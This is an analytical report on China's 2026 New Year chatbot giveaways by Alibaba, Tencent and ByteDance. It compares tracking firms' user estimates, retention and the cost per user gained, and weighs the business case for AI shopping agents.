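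AICPB's peak of 50 million daily users for Yuanbao is suspiciously close to Tencent's own figure of more than 50 million, announced a week before AICPB published its data. Pan and Goh also credit AICPB with the figure of nearly 200 million Qwen orders, which is Alibaba's. AICPB may therefore collect some company figures instead of measuring everything itself. It couldn't have done that for Qwen's daily users, because Alibaba hadn't disclosed an official number by the end of March, according to Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile* (2026). If AICPB did use Tencent's figure, its ranking compares Tencent's own count of Yuanbao users with an outsider's estimate of Qwen's.

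The starting level for Doubao is also strange. Pan and Goh wrote that its peak of over 100 million daily users was about four times the level of early February, which implies around 25 million. But Doubao had about 155 million weekly users in late 2025, according to Pekingnology's *China's Spring Festival AI war* (2026). At 25 million a day, the average weekly user would have opened China's most popular chatbot on barely more than one day a week. QuestMobile's figure of about 80 million implies between three and four days a week, which is easier to believe. By AICPB's count, the Gala helped Doubao quadruple its daily users, but by QuestMobile's the increase was 72 percent.

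### Did Qwen start at 7 million or 17 million?

Wallstreetcn's summary of the Morgan Stanley report says that Qwen had about 17 million daily users before the giveaway, while Pekingnology, citing Reuters, says 7 million. Qwen's peak on 7 February was just over four times the first figure and more than ten times the second.

The figure of 17 million daily users is probably a mistake. Wallstreetcn gives the same number for Qwen's average weekly users since the start of the year. Both can be right only if nearly everyone who used the app in a week used it every day, which is true of hardly any app. The weekly average must also leave out the giveaway, since the three big weeks in February would have pushed it above 50 million. Someone seems to have copied the weekly figure into the daily line. Wallstreetcn's "net increase" of 56.5 million is 73.5 million minus 17 million, so it repeats the error.

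The other evidence supports the figure of 7 million. DoNews' *月活从306万到1.58亿* reports that daily users rose by 51 million on 6 February. Wallstreetcn itself puts that day's total at 58.5 million, which leaves 7.5 million for the day before. AICPB's figure of under 10 million is consistent with this, though the two trackers agree on few other points.

### How a tracking firm makes an estimate

Outside firms typically estimate how many people use an app by following a panel, a sample of devices that report which apps their owners open, and scaling up the result. iResearch, one of the older firms, uses a database of behaviour monitored on computers and smart devices, according to its *2026年4月中国头部AI用户行为月报* (2026).

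*Monthly App Tracker*, a report from the investment bank Nomura, estimates that China had 1.28 billion monthly smartphone users in February (Shi and Guo, 2026). If a firm has a panel of 1 million phones, each phone represents 1,280 people. The firm would report 73.5 million Qwen users for 7 February if 57,400 panel phones opened the app that day, and 30 million if 23,400 did.

Sampling error can't explain a difference that large, since it would normally move an estimate from a panel of this size by about 1 percent. The firms must be tracking different kinds of people or counting different things.

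A panel made up mostly of phones in big cities could have missed many of Qwen's new users, because so many of its orders came from counties and rural areas. Firms can correct for this by giving more weight to phones outside big cities, but weights based on an ordinary month may not suit the New Year holiday.

Firms also differ in what they count as using a chatbot. QuestMobile counts stand-alone AI apps separately from AI plug-ins and from assistants that phone makers build in, according to TechNode's *QuestMobile China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026). Its figures for the Doubao and Yuanbao apps therefore probably leave out people who message Doubao inside Douyin or Yuanbao inside WeChat. Tencent may include the WeChat users in its own count, which would help explain why it reported 50 million daily users for Yuanbao when QuestMobile found 40.5 million. iResearch's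 2026 report combines use through apps, websites and individuals' own software. It publishes the result as an index, in which 100 is the average for the companies on its list, so nobody can check it against another firm's user count.

A user count can change greatly depending on which versions of a product it includes. DianDian put Tencent's note-taking assistant, ima, at 1.6 million users in February, counting only the app. Tencent's own figure, which included the PC version and a mini program in WeChat, was over 13 million.

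Xsignal counts use of Doubao's website as well as its app, but the website doesn't seem busy enough to explain Xsignal's higher totals. Xsignal put Doubao at around 500 million monthly users in March. QuestMobile's figure was probably about 330 million, since the consultancy Sinolytics, using QuestMobile's data, put Doubao at roughly twice the second-largest app. Doubao's website had 97 million visits in February, according to toolswithai's *China AI Products Web Traffic TOP 20* (2026), an anonymous page and so weak evidence. It had fewer visitors than that, since one person can make many visits. Qwen's site had only 32 million visits, fewer than in January, so web use can't account for much of the difference between the counts of 203 million and 322 million for Qwen either.

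A firm can count the same person twice when it counts devices, as 李 (2025) did in an earlier iResearch study, *2025年中国AI类App流量分析报告*. A person who uses several chatbots also appears in each one's total. QuestMobile evidently removes these duplicates when it measures the whole market, because in May it counted 499 million users of all stand-alone AI apps, while the totals for the top three add up to 679 million. 杜 and 罗 warn against adding up Xsignal's figures for the same reason. The 13 largest apps on its June list add up to about 1.37 billion users, more than the number of people in China with a smartphone.

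### How free drinks swell a monthly count

Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver in Beijing who normally uses Doubao, counts as one of Qwen's monthly users for February because he ordered a free milk tea through it over the holiday. "After that, I didn't use it again," he told the American broadcaster NPR.

This example uses invented numbers to show what happens when millions of people do the same. Suppose an app has 20 million regular users who each open it every other day, so it has 10 million users on an average day. In February the company gives away drinks, and 140 million new people each open the app once. The company stops the giveaway in March.

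| Month | Monthly users | Average daily users |
|---|---|---|
| January | 20 million | 10 million |
| February | 160 million | 15 million |
| March, if no newcomer returns | 20 million | 10 million |
| March, if a tenth become regulars | 34 million | 17 million |

In February, the monthly count grows eightfold but average daily use rises by only half, because 140 million one-time visits spread over 28 days add just 5 million a day. The monthly count can then fall sharply in March even if the giveaway succeeded. If a tenth of the newcomers become regulars, the monthly count drops by almost 80 percent, but 70 percent more people use the app on an average day than in January.

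Brief visits like Li's seem to have been common. Wallstreetcn reports that Qwen's users spent an average of 6.3 minutes a day in the app before the giveaway and 3 minutes a day in the week of 16 to 22 February.

Tencent announced 114 million monthly users for Yuanbao on 18 February, so the figure can't cover the whole month and presumably covers the previous 30 days. Under that method, someone who visits once stays in the total for 30 days. A count published on 10 March would still include everyone who came for a free drink on 9 February.

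### Where the firms agree

Both trackers rank Doubao first, with a peak about twice as high as the next chatbot's, but they disagree about whether Qwen or Yuanbao came second. In both sets of figures, Qwen's daily users at least tripled and Yuanbao's rose to at least two and a half times their earlier level. AICPB's starting figure for Yuanbao probably already reflects some of the giveaway, which began on 1 February.

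March is a better guide than February to Qwen's monthly users, because few people were still using vouchers by then. The two March estimates are also close, at 166 million from QuestMobile and 170 to 190 million from Xsignal, even though the firms differ widely on Doubao. Both are well above any January count for Qwen, including Alibaba's own. It is much less certain how far the app fell from its February high. Xsignal's figures imply a drop of at least 40 percent, while QuestMobile's weekly counts are consistent with almost no drop.

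## How many users stayed

Yuanbao lost most of its new daily users soon after New Year's Eve, while Doubao kept part of its gain. The Qwen app seemed to do best at first, but people could still spend its vouchers until 3 March, so the early figures were weak evidence that users would stay. From March to September, tracking firms estimated that Qwen had between 158 million and about 207 million monthly users, far more than in January. Qwen's users open the app much less often than Doubao's users open theirs.

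### The weeks after 16 February

Morgan Stanley compared the apps using QuestMobile's data, and Wallstreetcn summarised the results on 3 March. The table shows the average minutes per user per day.

| App | Before the giveaway | 2 to 8 February | 9 to 15 February | 16 to 22 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 10.2 | not given | not given | 8.7 |
| Yuanbao | about 9.6 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen app | 6.3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

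Yuanbao's starting figure is a calculation from the reported fall of about 32 percent since January.

The average time people spent in Qwen rose slightly in the week the vouchers went live, perhaps because they kept retrying orders while the app was overloaded. Two weeks later it had fallen by more than half. In its second summary, Wallstreetcn took this as a sign that people were redeeming vouchers rather than using the AI for anything else. That is probably right for the holiday, but short visits aren't necessarily a bad sign for a shopping agent, since ordering tea should take less time than getting help with an essay.

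The average time per user can also fall when regular users spend as much time in the app as before. Suppose Doubao's 84 million daily users of 10 February kept spending 10.2 minutes a day, and the 60.5 million extra people on New Year's Eve spent 6.6 minutes each. The overall average would be 8.7 minutes, the same as Doubao's average for that week, even though total time in the app had risen by almost half. Yuanbao's average recovered a little in the week its giveaway ended, possibly because some of the people who had come only for the draws had already left.

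Wallstreetcn ranked the apps by how well they kept their daily users after 16 February, but gave no daily numbers. Yuanbao came last, with its daily users almost back to their earlier level. Doubao's daily users fell noticeably from their peak but settled above their earlier level. Qwen's daily users stayed furthest above their earlier level.

The comparison favored Qwen. ByteDance's cash draws ended on 16 February and Tencent's on 17 February, so the bank measured Doubao and Yuanbao after their giveaways, while Qwen's users could still get free tea on every day the bank could have measured. Morgan Stanley acknowledged this and said Qwen's figures should be checked again once the vouchers had expired.

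Baidu's stand-alone Ernie app lost 27 percent of its weekly users in the week after its peak, even though the giveaway had more than two weeks left.

Yuanbao was much better at attracting users than at keeping them. On 27 February, Nikkei Asia reported that Yuanbao had gained the second-most new users over the holiday, after Doubao, according to data from MoonFox, another tracking firm. This is compatible with Morgan Stanley's ranking, because someone who installs an app for a cash draw counts as a new user even if they delete it the next day.

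### After the vouchers expired

April was the first full month in which users could no longer redeem Qwen's New Year vouchers. The table shows monthly users in millions, grouped by tracking firm because the firms' totals aren't comparable.

| Firm and month | Doubao | Qwen app | Yuanbao | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestMobile, March | 345 | 166 | – | – |
| QuestMobile, May | 382 | 167 | – | 130 |
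| QuestMobile, September | 419 | 158 | – | 123 |
| Xsignal, January | about 330 | 72 | – | – |
| Xsignal, February | – | 322 | about 130 | – |
| Xsignal, March to May | about 500 | 170 to 190 | – | – |
| Xsignal, June | 528 | about 207 | 79 | 165 |
| Xsignal, July | 529 | 177 | – | 139 |
| iResearch, April (devices) | 438 | 192 | 87 | 102 |

The approximate figures for January, February and June are calculations from percentage changes that 杜 and 罗 reported.

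QuestMobile's count of Qwen users barely changed in the months after the vouchers expired. *China's AI app market* (Zhu, 2026) used the firm's data to show that Qwen grew faster than any other leading app between January and March. After that it stopped growing. TechNode (2026) dated the half-year figures to May, but 凤凰网's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) repeated them in August without naming a month, so they may be from June.

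The September figures come from 观点网's *QuestMobile：9月AI综合助手用户达11.57亿 同比增长44%* (2026). Qwen had lost 9 million users since the half-year count, while the number of people using any stand-alone AI app had grown from 499 million to 546 million. The proportion of those people using Qwen fell from about 33 percent in May to 29 percent in September. The proportion using Doubao stayed at about 77 percent, so Doubao grew with the market.

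DoNews reported that the same September total was up 5,077 percent from a year earlier. The arithmetic is correct, but the increase is little evidence of the giveaway's effect because Alibaba hadn't yet relaunched the app a year earlier, when it had only about 3 million monthly users under its old name.

Xsignal's series has a much higher peak and a steeper fall. Qwen had recovered somewhat by June but then lost 14.55 percent of its users in July, as 杜 and 罗 reported. The July fall probably wasn't caused by people who had joined for the free tea leaving late, since 13 of the 20 largest AI apps lost users that month, and DeepSeek, which had taken no part in the giveaways, lost 15.9 percent. School holidays may partly explain the losses, since ByteDance's study app lost 40 percent.

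According to that article's headline, "Qwen" had dropped below ten million users. This Qwen is a separate, much smaller Alibaba app that Xsignal lists under the English name, not the chatbot that gave away the tea.

Yuanbao did worse, losing nearly 40 percent of its February users by June, by Xsignal's count. 杜 and 罗 reported further falls in July and August. They treated the losses as evidence of how well red envelopes recruit users, not of how Tencent's AI business was doing overall. Tencent was by then putting more people and money into WorkBuddy, an AI agent for office work, so reduced promotion of Yuanbao may explain some of the later decline.

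### What share of the newcomers stayed

Measuring retention properly requires following the same people over time. A tracking firm could do this by checking which of the phones that opened Qwen on 7 February opened it again in April. The published figures are only monthly totals, which don't change when one person leaves and another joins.

User totals can still set an upper limit on how many people stayed. Xsignal counted 322 million Qwen users in February and 177 million in July, so at least 145 million of the February users, or 45 percent, weren't using the app in July. The true share must be higher, because some of July's users would have joined after February.

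Qwen had 250 million more users in February than in January. How many of these newcomers could have stayed until July depends on how many of the January users left. If none had left, at most 105 million newcomers remained, or 42 percent. If a third had left, up to 129 million could have remained, or just over half.

QuestMobile's figures don't allow the same calculation, because its full count for February isn't public.

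### How often they came back

The number of monthly users can stay stable even if many of them rarely open the app. According to QuestMobile's autumn report, published on 3 November, the average Doubao user opened the app 72 times in September, compared with 65.9 times for DeepSeek, 38.7 for Yuanbao, and fewer than 20 each for Qwen and Ernie.

Multiplying opens per user by monthly users gives each app's total opens for September. Doubao's 419 million users opened it about 30 billion times, while Qwen's 158 million users opened it at most 3.2 billion times. Doubao therefore had less than three times as many users as Qwen but more than nine times as many opens. DeepSeek's users, though fewer than Qwen's, opened it about 8 billion times.

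Qwen's average of about 20 opens a month per user probably reflects a small group that uses the app often and a large group that rarely does. If the rare users opened it four times in September and the frequent ones opened it 72 times, like the average Doubao user, fewer than a quarter were frequent users. That would be at most about 37 million people, which is still a large group for an app that probably had about 7 million daily users before the vouchers for free tea. Some of them would have come without the vouchers.

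iResearch found a similar pattern in April. Qwen had more than twice as many monthly devices as Yuanbao, but Alibaba's lead over Tencent in daily users was small. iResearch gave Alibaba 240 points and Tencent 229 on an index that combines apps, websites and individuals' use of the models in their own software. (The scores average 200, although by iResearch's definition they should average 100. If it added 100 to each score, Alibaba's real lead was about 9 percent rather than 5 percent.) Yuanbao's website is also busier than Qwen's, which narrows the gap. But both firms' data suggest that Qwen has many users who seldom return.

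Some of this is because Alibaba designed the app as a shopping agent. People order food or book flights less often than they have questions, so even a satisfied user may open it only once a week. An order is also worth more to Alibaba than a question about homework. Ten visits a month would be a good result if several ended in a purchase and a poor one if the user was only looking for another voucher, but QuestMobile's averages don't distinguish between these cases.

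Doubao's users were also becoming slightly less active. On average, they opened the app 6.1 percent less often in September than in June and spent 7.8 percent less time in it, while DeepSeek's users opened their app more often and spent more time in it. Doubao had gained tens of millions of users over the summer, which may have lowered its averages because new users tend to be less active. Holidays and the start of the school year could also have affected the figures.

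### How much of the growth came from the giveaways

It is impossible to know exactly how many people would be using Qwen without the vouchers, because nobody ran an experiment. Alibaba could have offered the vouchers in only some cities and compared usage there with usage in other cities in June, but it offered them nationwide.

The next best approach is to compare apps that took part with apps that didn't. iResearch published each app's compound growth rate over the three months to April. If the rate is monthly and starts from January, it implies these changes.

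| App | New Year offer | Devices in April (millions) | Implied devices in January (millions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen app | Vouchers and cash | 192 | 46 | +314% |
| Doubao | Cash and prizes | 438 | 270 | +62% |
| Yuanbao | Cash | 87 | 66 | +32% |
| DeepSeek | None | 102 | 95 | +7% |
| Ant Afu | Cash for new users | 44 | 41 | +6% |
| Ernie (stand-alone app) | Cash | 7.6 | 8.0 | −6% |

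iResearch itself credits the red envelopes and other incentives for the growth of the top three. DeepSeek's small increase supports that, since it suggests that general enthusiasm for chatbots wasn't enough to produce such large gains. DeepSeek isn't a perfect comparison, though. The giveaways may have drawn some of its users away, in which case it would have grown more in a normal year.

The amount a company spent clearly wasn't the only thing that mattered. Ernie and Ant Afu both offered cash, and neither did better than DeepSeek. Baidu's stand-alone Ernie app was a weak test, though, because Baidu spread its money over a long period and gave much of it away inside its search app.

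Many of Yuanbao's former daily visitors may now use it only once or twice a month. That could explain both its increase of a third and Morgan Stanley's finding that the chatbot's daily users fell almost to their old level.

### Would Qwen have grown anyway?

Qwen was already gaining roughly 20 million users a month before the giveaway, going from 40 million in mid-December to 72 million in January, according to Xsignal. At that rate, it would have had about 170 million users in June and 190 million in July, slightly more than Xsignal found in July. The giveaway may have brought people to the app a few months early, and growth may have stopped afterwards because the people most likely to join had already done so.

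Qwen probably couldn't have kept up that pace for six months without a large campaign. A relaunched app first attracts the people most curious about it, and each further million users is usually harder to attract. Doubao and DeepSeek also already had most of the people looking for a chatbot. The giveaway may well have reached people who would never have looked for one, such as the over-60s making their first online purchase. But Qwen was already growing before the giveaway, so the vouchers can't account for the whole difference between January and July.

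Alibaba also changed the app substantially after the holiday. In April it released a new model, Qwen3.6-Max, and added an agent that makes spreadsheets. By May it had fully connected Qwen to Taobao, so people could shop there through the chatbot. 杜 and 罗 noted that Alibaba was putting Qwen into cars, phones and headphones. The app led their ranking of media attention every month from April to August, which suggests that publicity continued long after the New Year.

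QuestMobile had already counted 166 million users in March, before the April models or the full Taobao link, so those changes can't explain the original jump, but they could explain why the count didn't fall much further afterwards. If occasional users were leaving all spring while new features attracted others, the total would look as stable as if the February visitors had stayed.

The causes are harder to separate for Doubao because ByteDance released its video model Seedance 2.0 on 12 February, started the cash draws on 13 February, released the Doubao 2.0 model on 14 February and appeared in the Gala on 16 February. Diandian's *Seedance 2.0 boosted the rapid growth of tofu buns after the festival* (2026) credits the video model in its headline, where "tofu buns" is a mistranslation of Doubao. Doubao, which many people were already using, could also have gained from all four events.

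QuestMobile's count of Doubao users rose by 74 million between March and September, when there was no New Year money on offer. The count grew even though ByteDance began selling subscriptions in May. Some of this growth could have come from people who heard about the app from friends who had joined in February. But the giveaway lasted only four days, so the product's quality and its promotion in Douyin seem likelier to explain six more months of growth.

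### One drink or a lasting gain

The strongest evidence that Qwen made a lasting gain is its monthly total in September, which was still more than double Xsignal's January figure and close to QuestMobile's March figure. Vouchers that expired in March can't explain use in September. 杜 and 罗 concluded from Xsignal's half-year data that some of the new users had stayed. People who have linked a Taobao account and ordered once also have less to set up the next time, as WeChat's users did after linking a bank card.

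In a mostly favourable commentary, DoNews argued that Qwen can complete real purchases through Alibaba's services, which rivals can't easily copy. But DoNews also named retention after the subsidies as one of Qwen's weaknesses, and attributed the app's rise to Alibaba's existing businesses rather than to natural growth.

Good evidence also supports the view that most people came for a drink. According to Xsignal's figures, nearly half of the February users, at a minimum, had left by July. There were only about one and a half orders per first-time buyer during the giveaway, and the average visit got shorter over the holiday. Many remaining users seem to open the app only occasionally.

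Both views can be true because Qwen gained so many users in February. If only one in five of the 250 million additional users stayed, that would still be 50 million people, more than most Chinese chatbots have in a month. By spring, Qwen probably still had tens of millions of users it wouldn't otherwise have had, but far fewer than the February total suggests, and many of them don't use it much. The number of people who ordered again at full price would be better evidence than any monthly total, but Alibaba's holiday figures include only orders and first purchases.

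## Whether the spending paid off

Alibaba paid roughly 30 to 50 yuan for each extra monthly user that the Qwen app still had in July. That would be cheap if those users shop through the app for years, but expensive if they only wanted a free drink. Alibaba has published very little about what they went on to buy.

### What each new Qwen user cost

Xsignal counted 72 million monthly users in January and 177 million in July, a gain of 105 million. The 3 billion yuan that Alibaba announced, as Chen reported, works out to a cost of 29 yuan (about $4) per extra user. Morgan Stanley's estimate of 5 billion yuan works out to 48 yuan (about $7). Other user counts give different results.

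| User counts compared | Monthly users gained | Cost each at 3 billion yuan | Cost each at 5 billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xsignal, January to February | 250 million | 12 yuan | 20 yuan |
| iResearch, January to April (devices) | 146 million | 21 yuan | 34 yuan |
| Xsignal, January to July | 105 million | 29 yuan | 48 yuan |
| Alibaba in January, QuestMobile in March | 66 million | 45 yuan | 76 yuan |

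The giveaway looks cheapest using the February count because that count includes people who used Qwen only to get one drink. Comparing Alibaba's count with QuestMobile's is the least reliable method, since the two may define a user differently, but it shows how expensive the campaign was if Qwen already had 100 million users before it began. The highest cost in each column is almost four times the lowest, so the choice of user count affects the result more than whether Alibaba spent 3 billion or 5 billion.

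These calculations also assume that every new user came because of the vouchers, but Qwen was already growing quickly before February. If half of the users gained by July would have come anyway, each user the vouchers attracted cost 57 or 95 yuan.

Extra daily users cost much more. By QuestMobile's count, Qwen had about 66 million more users on 7 February than before the giveaway, which works out to 45 or 75 yuan each, but many of them were there for one day. No tracking firm seems to have published a daily count for the months after the holiday. QuestMobile's September figures allow a rough estimate:

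1. Users opened Qwen at most 3.2 billion times that month, or about 105 million times a day.
2. If people who used the app on a given day opened it three times, it had about 35 million daily users, 28 million more than before the giveaway. Each extra daily user then cost 107 yuan at 3 billion, or 179 yuan at 5 billion.
3. If they opened it five times, the gain was only 14 million, and each extra daily user cost 214 or 357 yuan.

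Both figures for opens per day are guesses. For either guess, the true cost is higher than the one given, because there were at most 3.2 billion opens.

There doesn't seem to be a sound public figure for what a Chinese company normally pays to win an app user. Advertising prices wouldn't be a good substitute if they cover only the download, since many people soon stop using an app they download. It is better to compare Alibaba's spending with Tencent's. iResearch's figures imply that Yuanbao gained about 21 million monthly devices between January and April, so Tencent spent its 1 billion yuan at a rate of about 48 yuan per device. On the same firm's figures, Alibaba spent 21 to 34 yuan per device, so it probably got more for its money than Tencent did.

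Many of Qwen's new users were already Alibaba customers. People had to link a Taobao account before they could order, and most presumably had one already. Alibaba was paying these customers to order through Qwen instead, which is worth 30 to 50 yuan each only if they then buy more or would otherwise have taken their business to a rival's chatbot.

### The case for a chatbot that shops

KrASIA argued that Alibaba was subsidising a behaviour, asking a chatbot to buy something, and that it could eventually earn a commission or service fee on the purchases. For that plan to work, four things have to be true:

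1. A free order starts a habit.
2. People will let a chatbot buy for them when they are paying.
3. Those purchases bring in commissions or fees that Alibaba wouldn't have earned anyway.
4. That income is greater than the cost of running the model.

The evidence that people formed a habit of shopping with AI is mixed. About 140 million people had tried AI shopping through Qwen by the end of February. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), published in August, put the total at 250 million. Roughly 110 million people therefore tried it for the first time after February, when the New Year vouchers had expired or were about to. Some of them may have had other discounts, but the increase suggests that people also try shopping agents for reasons other than free tea.

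But the 250 million is a cumulative total, so it still includes someone who ordered one milk tea in February and then deleted the app. QuestMobile counted 167 million monthly Qwen users in June, according to 洞见新研社's *2026，千问元宝静悄悄* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, at least 83 million of the people who had tried AI shopping, or a third, didn't use the app that month. The share who didn't shop with it must have been higher, since people also use Qwen to ask questions. 饶 (2026) similarly wrote in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that the 250 million shows the potential, but Alibaba still has to prove that the agent completes its tasks and that people go on to buy.

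### What happened at Walmart

Some of the best evidence on whether people will buy inside a chatbot comes from the American retailer Walmart. In October 2025 it announced a partnership with OpenAI to let people pay for its goods without leaving ChatGPT. From November it offered about 200,000 products this way, according to Search Engine Land's *Walmart*.

Walmart executive Daniel Danker told Wired that shoppers bought products sold inside the chat at only a third of the rate of products that sent them to Walmart's own website.

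The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, so the two groups of products may have been different, and someone who clicks through to a shop may already be keener to buy. But Walmart, which had the full data, changed its approach and is now putting its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. OpenAI also pulled back from checkout inside ChatGPT to concentrate on helping people find products, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). The clothing company Gap, by contrast, announced that people would be able to buy its products directly in Gemini.

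Alibaba had an advantage over OpenAI because Taobao, its delivery service and Alipay were already connected to the Qwen app, so people could pay with one tap. KrASIA also suggested that people often want to compare options, combine several items or return to a decision later. Few people do any of that for a cup of tea, so Walmart's result is a better guide to how Qwen will do with larger purchases.

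Danker also told Wired that ChatGPT brought in new customers at about twice the rate of search engines, so a chatbot can be useful to a shop even if people prefer to pay outside the chat. This matters more for Alibaba than for OpenAI, because Alibaba still makes the sale if someone asks Qwen for advice and then buys on Taobao.

Alibaba seems to be preparing for people to shop either through its chatbot or in its existing shopping app. In May it fully connected Taobao to the Qwen app, which it had promoted with free tea, but it also launched a Qwen Shopping Assistant inside the Taobao app that offers the same kind of help. Tencent chose to send Yuanbao users to a retailer. Since July, they have been able to search for a product in the chatbot and then go to JD.com's mini program to complete the order, 洞见新研社 reported.

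### Would the commissions cover the costs?

A purchase through Qwen adds to Alibaba's income only if the customer wouldn't otherwise have made it on Taobao or in the delivery app. If someone uses Qwen to order tea they would have ordered in the delivery app anyway, Alibaba earns nothing extra and also has to pay to run the language model.

Tea, the main purchase during the giveaway, was also a poor source of profit. Orders went through Alibaba's fast-delivery business, which was still losing money. Alibaba aims to make rapid retail profitable as a whole in the financial year ending in March 2029, 饶 reported. Until then, more tea orders could add to its losses, although higher volume can also make each delivery cheaper.

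Suppose Alibaba keeps 1 yuan from each extra tea order after paying the rider, but before paying to run the model. At 29 to 48 yuan per user gained, each of those users would have to place 29 to 48 extra orders for Alibaba to recover the cost of the giveaway. At one extra order a month, that would take about two and a half to four years. If Alibaba earned a 10 percent commission on a 400-yuan hotel room, one extra booking would bring in 40 yuan. The app's travel business may therefore matter more to the result than its tea business, even though tea made the campaign famous.

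Alibaba also has to pay to run the model. In the first six days, people made about 34 "Qwen, help me" requests for every order. If that ratio continued and each order earned 1 yuan, Alibaba would lose money if the average request cost more than about 0.03 yuan. There are probably more requests per order now, because people without vouchers have less reason to order but still have questions. Alibaba doesn't publish the cost of a request, so outsiders can't tell whether it is below 0.03 yuan.

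Shopping by chatbot could also reduce Taobao's existing income. Alibaba reported earning 82.5 billion yuan in April to June from advertising and marketing services sold to merchants. A page of results can show a shopper many advertisements, while an agent that suggests three drinks has room for very few. If shopping by chatbot became common, Alibaba would have to charge merchants for a place among the suggestions or find another way to replace the lost advertising income. Charging for a place would give people a good reason to distrust the suggestions.

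The plan could still succeed if Alibaba earns more from travel, cuts the cost of running its models or wins customers from rivals.

### The comparison with WeChat Pay

In an NPR report republished by Michigan Public, George Chen, a technology analyst at the consultancy Asia Group, said the holiday spending reminded him of the fight between Alibaba's and Tencent's payment apps a decade earlier, which he thought had helped Chinese e-commerce grow quickly. "History is repeating," he said. He may well be right about the industry, because competition can get people to adopt a useful technology even if some of the companies never earn their money back.

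The comparison with WeChat Pay is a weaker reason to expect a particular chatbot to keep its users. Linking a bank card gave people a reason to keep using WeChat Pay, and the service became more useful as friends and shops joined, since users could then pay them. People also already had WeChat open all day to talk to friends.

A chatbot has few of these advantages. Anyone can install Doubao in a minute and ask it what they would ask another chatbot, and its answers are just as good if their friends use Qwen. People can also keep several chatbots on their phones and use whichever is giving something away. Li Hao, the delivery driver who got his free tea from Qwen, went back to Doubao without losing anything.

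Alibaba's vouchers were closer to the 2014 red envelopes than Tencent's cash draws were. People who sent red envelopes on WeChat were using the payment service for its real purpose, and people who ordered tea through Qwen were using the feature Alibaba wanted them to adopt. But someone who forwarded a Yuanbao link learned almost nothing about what Yuanbao could do.

However, a shopping agent can make it harder for customers to switch. Once Qwen has a customer's address, payment method and past orders, she can ask for "the usual" and have it delivered to her office. A new chatbot would need all of that information again. The more she buys, the better Qwen's suggestions should become, and the more inconvenient it is to leave.

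This is a serious argument, but much of that information belongs to her Taobao and Alipay accounts. Alibaba had most of it before she installed Qwen, and she can still use it in the Taobao app if she deletes the chatbot. The information ties her to Alibaba's shops more than to its chatbot. She can order tea from Alibaba and ask Doubao for help with her homework, which is roughly consistent with QuestMobile's figures on how often people open each app. Tencent can also connect Yuanbao to WeChat Pay, so Alibaba isn't the only company with a payment method on file.

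Control over the shops could keep users more effectively than stored data. Taobao was among the apps that barred ByteDance's phone assistant in October. If Alibaba lets only its own agent order on Taobao, people who want an AI to shop there will have to use Qwen or the assistant inside Taobao, however good Doubao is. But Alibaba could have imposed that restriction without the tea giveaway. Morgan Stanley similarly warned about the giveaways in general, Wallstreetcn reported, saying that spending alone can't buy a lasting advantage and that the product and its links to other services will decide the outcome.

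### What Alibaba and Tencent told investors

Before Alibaba reported the costs, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in March that connecting the company's consumer services to the Qwen app had "generated significant new users" and transactions, according to 24/7 Wall St. He presented this as part of the previous quarter's results, although Alibaba had not made the main connections until January.

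On 13 May, Alibaba reported an operating loss of 848 million yuan for January to March, compared with a profit of 28.5 billion yuan a year earlier. It also had a free cash outflow of 17.3 billion yuan. The company listed attracting users to the Qwen app as one of three main reasons for the change in cash flow, along with fast delivery and cloud infrastructure.

The giveaway can explain only a small part of the fall in profit. Alibaba's adjusted profit, which leaves out items such as staff share awards, fell by 27.5 billion yuan, from 32.6 billion to 5.1 billion. A campaign costing 3 billion to 5 billion yuan would account for 11 to 18 percent of that fall. This was still a large sum for a single promotion, since 5 billion yuan is about as much as the whole group's adjusted profit for the quarter.

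Alibaba didn't present the campaign to investors as a major success. Its news summary of the results (Alibaba, 2026) promoted the full link with Taobao and a partnership that let people arrange trips with China Eastern Airlines, but didn't mention the free tea. In March it had also set up a new business group, Alibaba Token Hub, to focus on selling developers and companies access to its models, which was a more direct way to make money from AI than commissions on tea. It expected income from AI models and applications to exceed an annual rate of 30 billion yuan by the end of 2026.

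Tencent said even less about its campaign. The slides for its January to March results don't discuss the red envelopes. Tencent (2026) mentioned Yuanbao mainly as one of 131 internal products that used its new model and as one of several apps from which people could control AI agents. It published retention figures for its coding and office agents, CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy (more than 60 percent for active users and more than 80 percent for paying ones), but not for Yuanbao. If Yuanbao's retention had been similar, Tencent would have had good reason to publish it.

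The cost was also much easier for Tencent to absorb. It spent 11.3 billion yuan on marketing in the quarter, well above a year earlier but 13 percent less than in the previous quarter, which had no New Year campaign. Its adjusted operating profit still rose 9 percent from a year earlier, so investors are unlikely to have noticed the 1 billion yuan it gave away in red envelopes.

### The losses after the holiday

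In the summer Alibaba began to report AI Labs and Applications as a separate unit, which combines its model laboratories, the Qwen app and the office agent QwenWork. Alibaba published the unit's first figures in August, and the next set came out in November.

| Quarter | Revenue (billion yuan) | Adjusted loss (billion yuan) | Loss a year earlier (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2026 | 3.3 | 13.9 | 3.2 |
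| July to September 2026 | 4.4 | 10.5 | 3.4 |

The giveaway came too early to explain the loss of 13.9 billion yuan. The last vouchers expired on 3 March, four weeks before the quarter began. Alibaba attributed the larger loss to investment in AI and the higher cost of inference (the computing needed each time the Qwen app answers a request), and did not mention marketing.

The giveaway may have added to Alibaba's costs indirectly, because users who stayed after the free tea kept asking questions, and each answer costs money. Older kinds of apps, such as messaging services, can serve another user for almost nothing. With a chatbot, as 饶 pointed out, a larger audience doesn't automatically bring a profit, and people who use it often or give it complicated tasks cost the most. Alibaba could therefore lose more money if it succeeds in turning free-tea customers into regular users.

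The unit's loss from July to September comes to about 66 yuan for each of Qwen's 158 million monthly users in September. Much of the loss came from developing models and from the office business, so this figure isn't the cost of serving those users. But it covers only three months and is still higher than most of the estimates above of what Alibaba paid to win each extra user. Since the spring, the loss had narrowed and revenue had risen by about a third.

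### Charging for the expensive features

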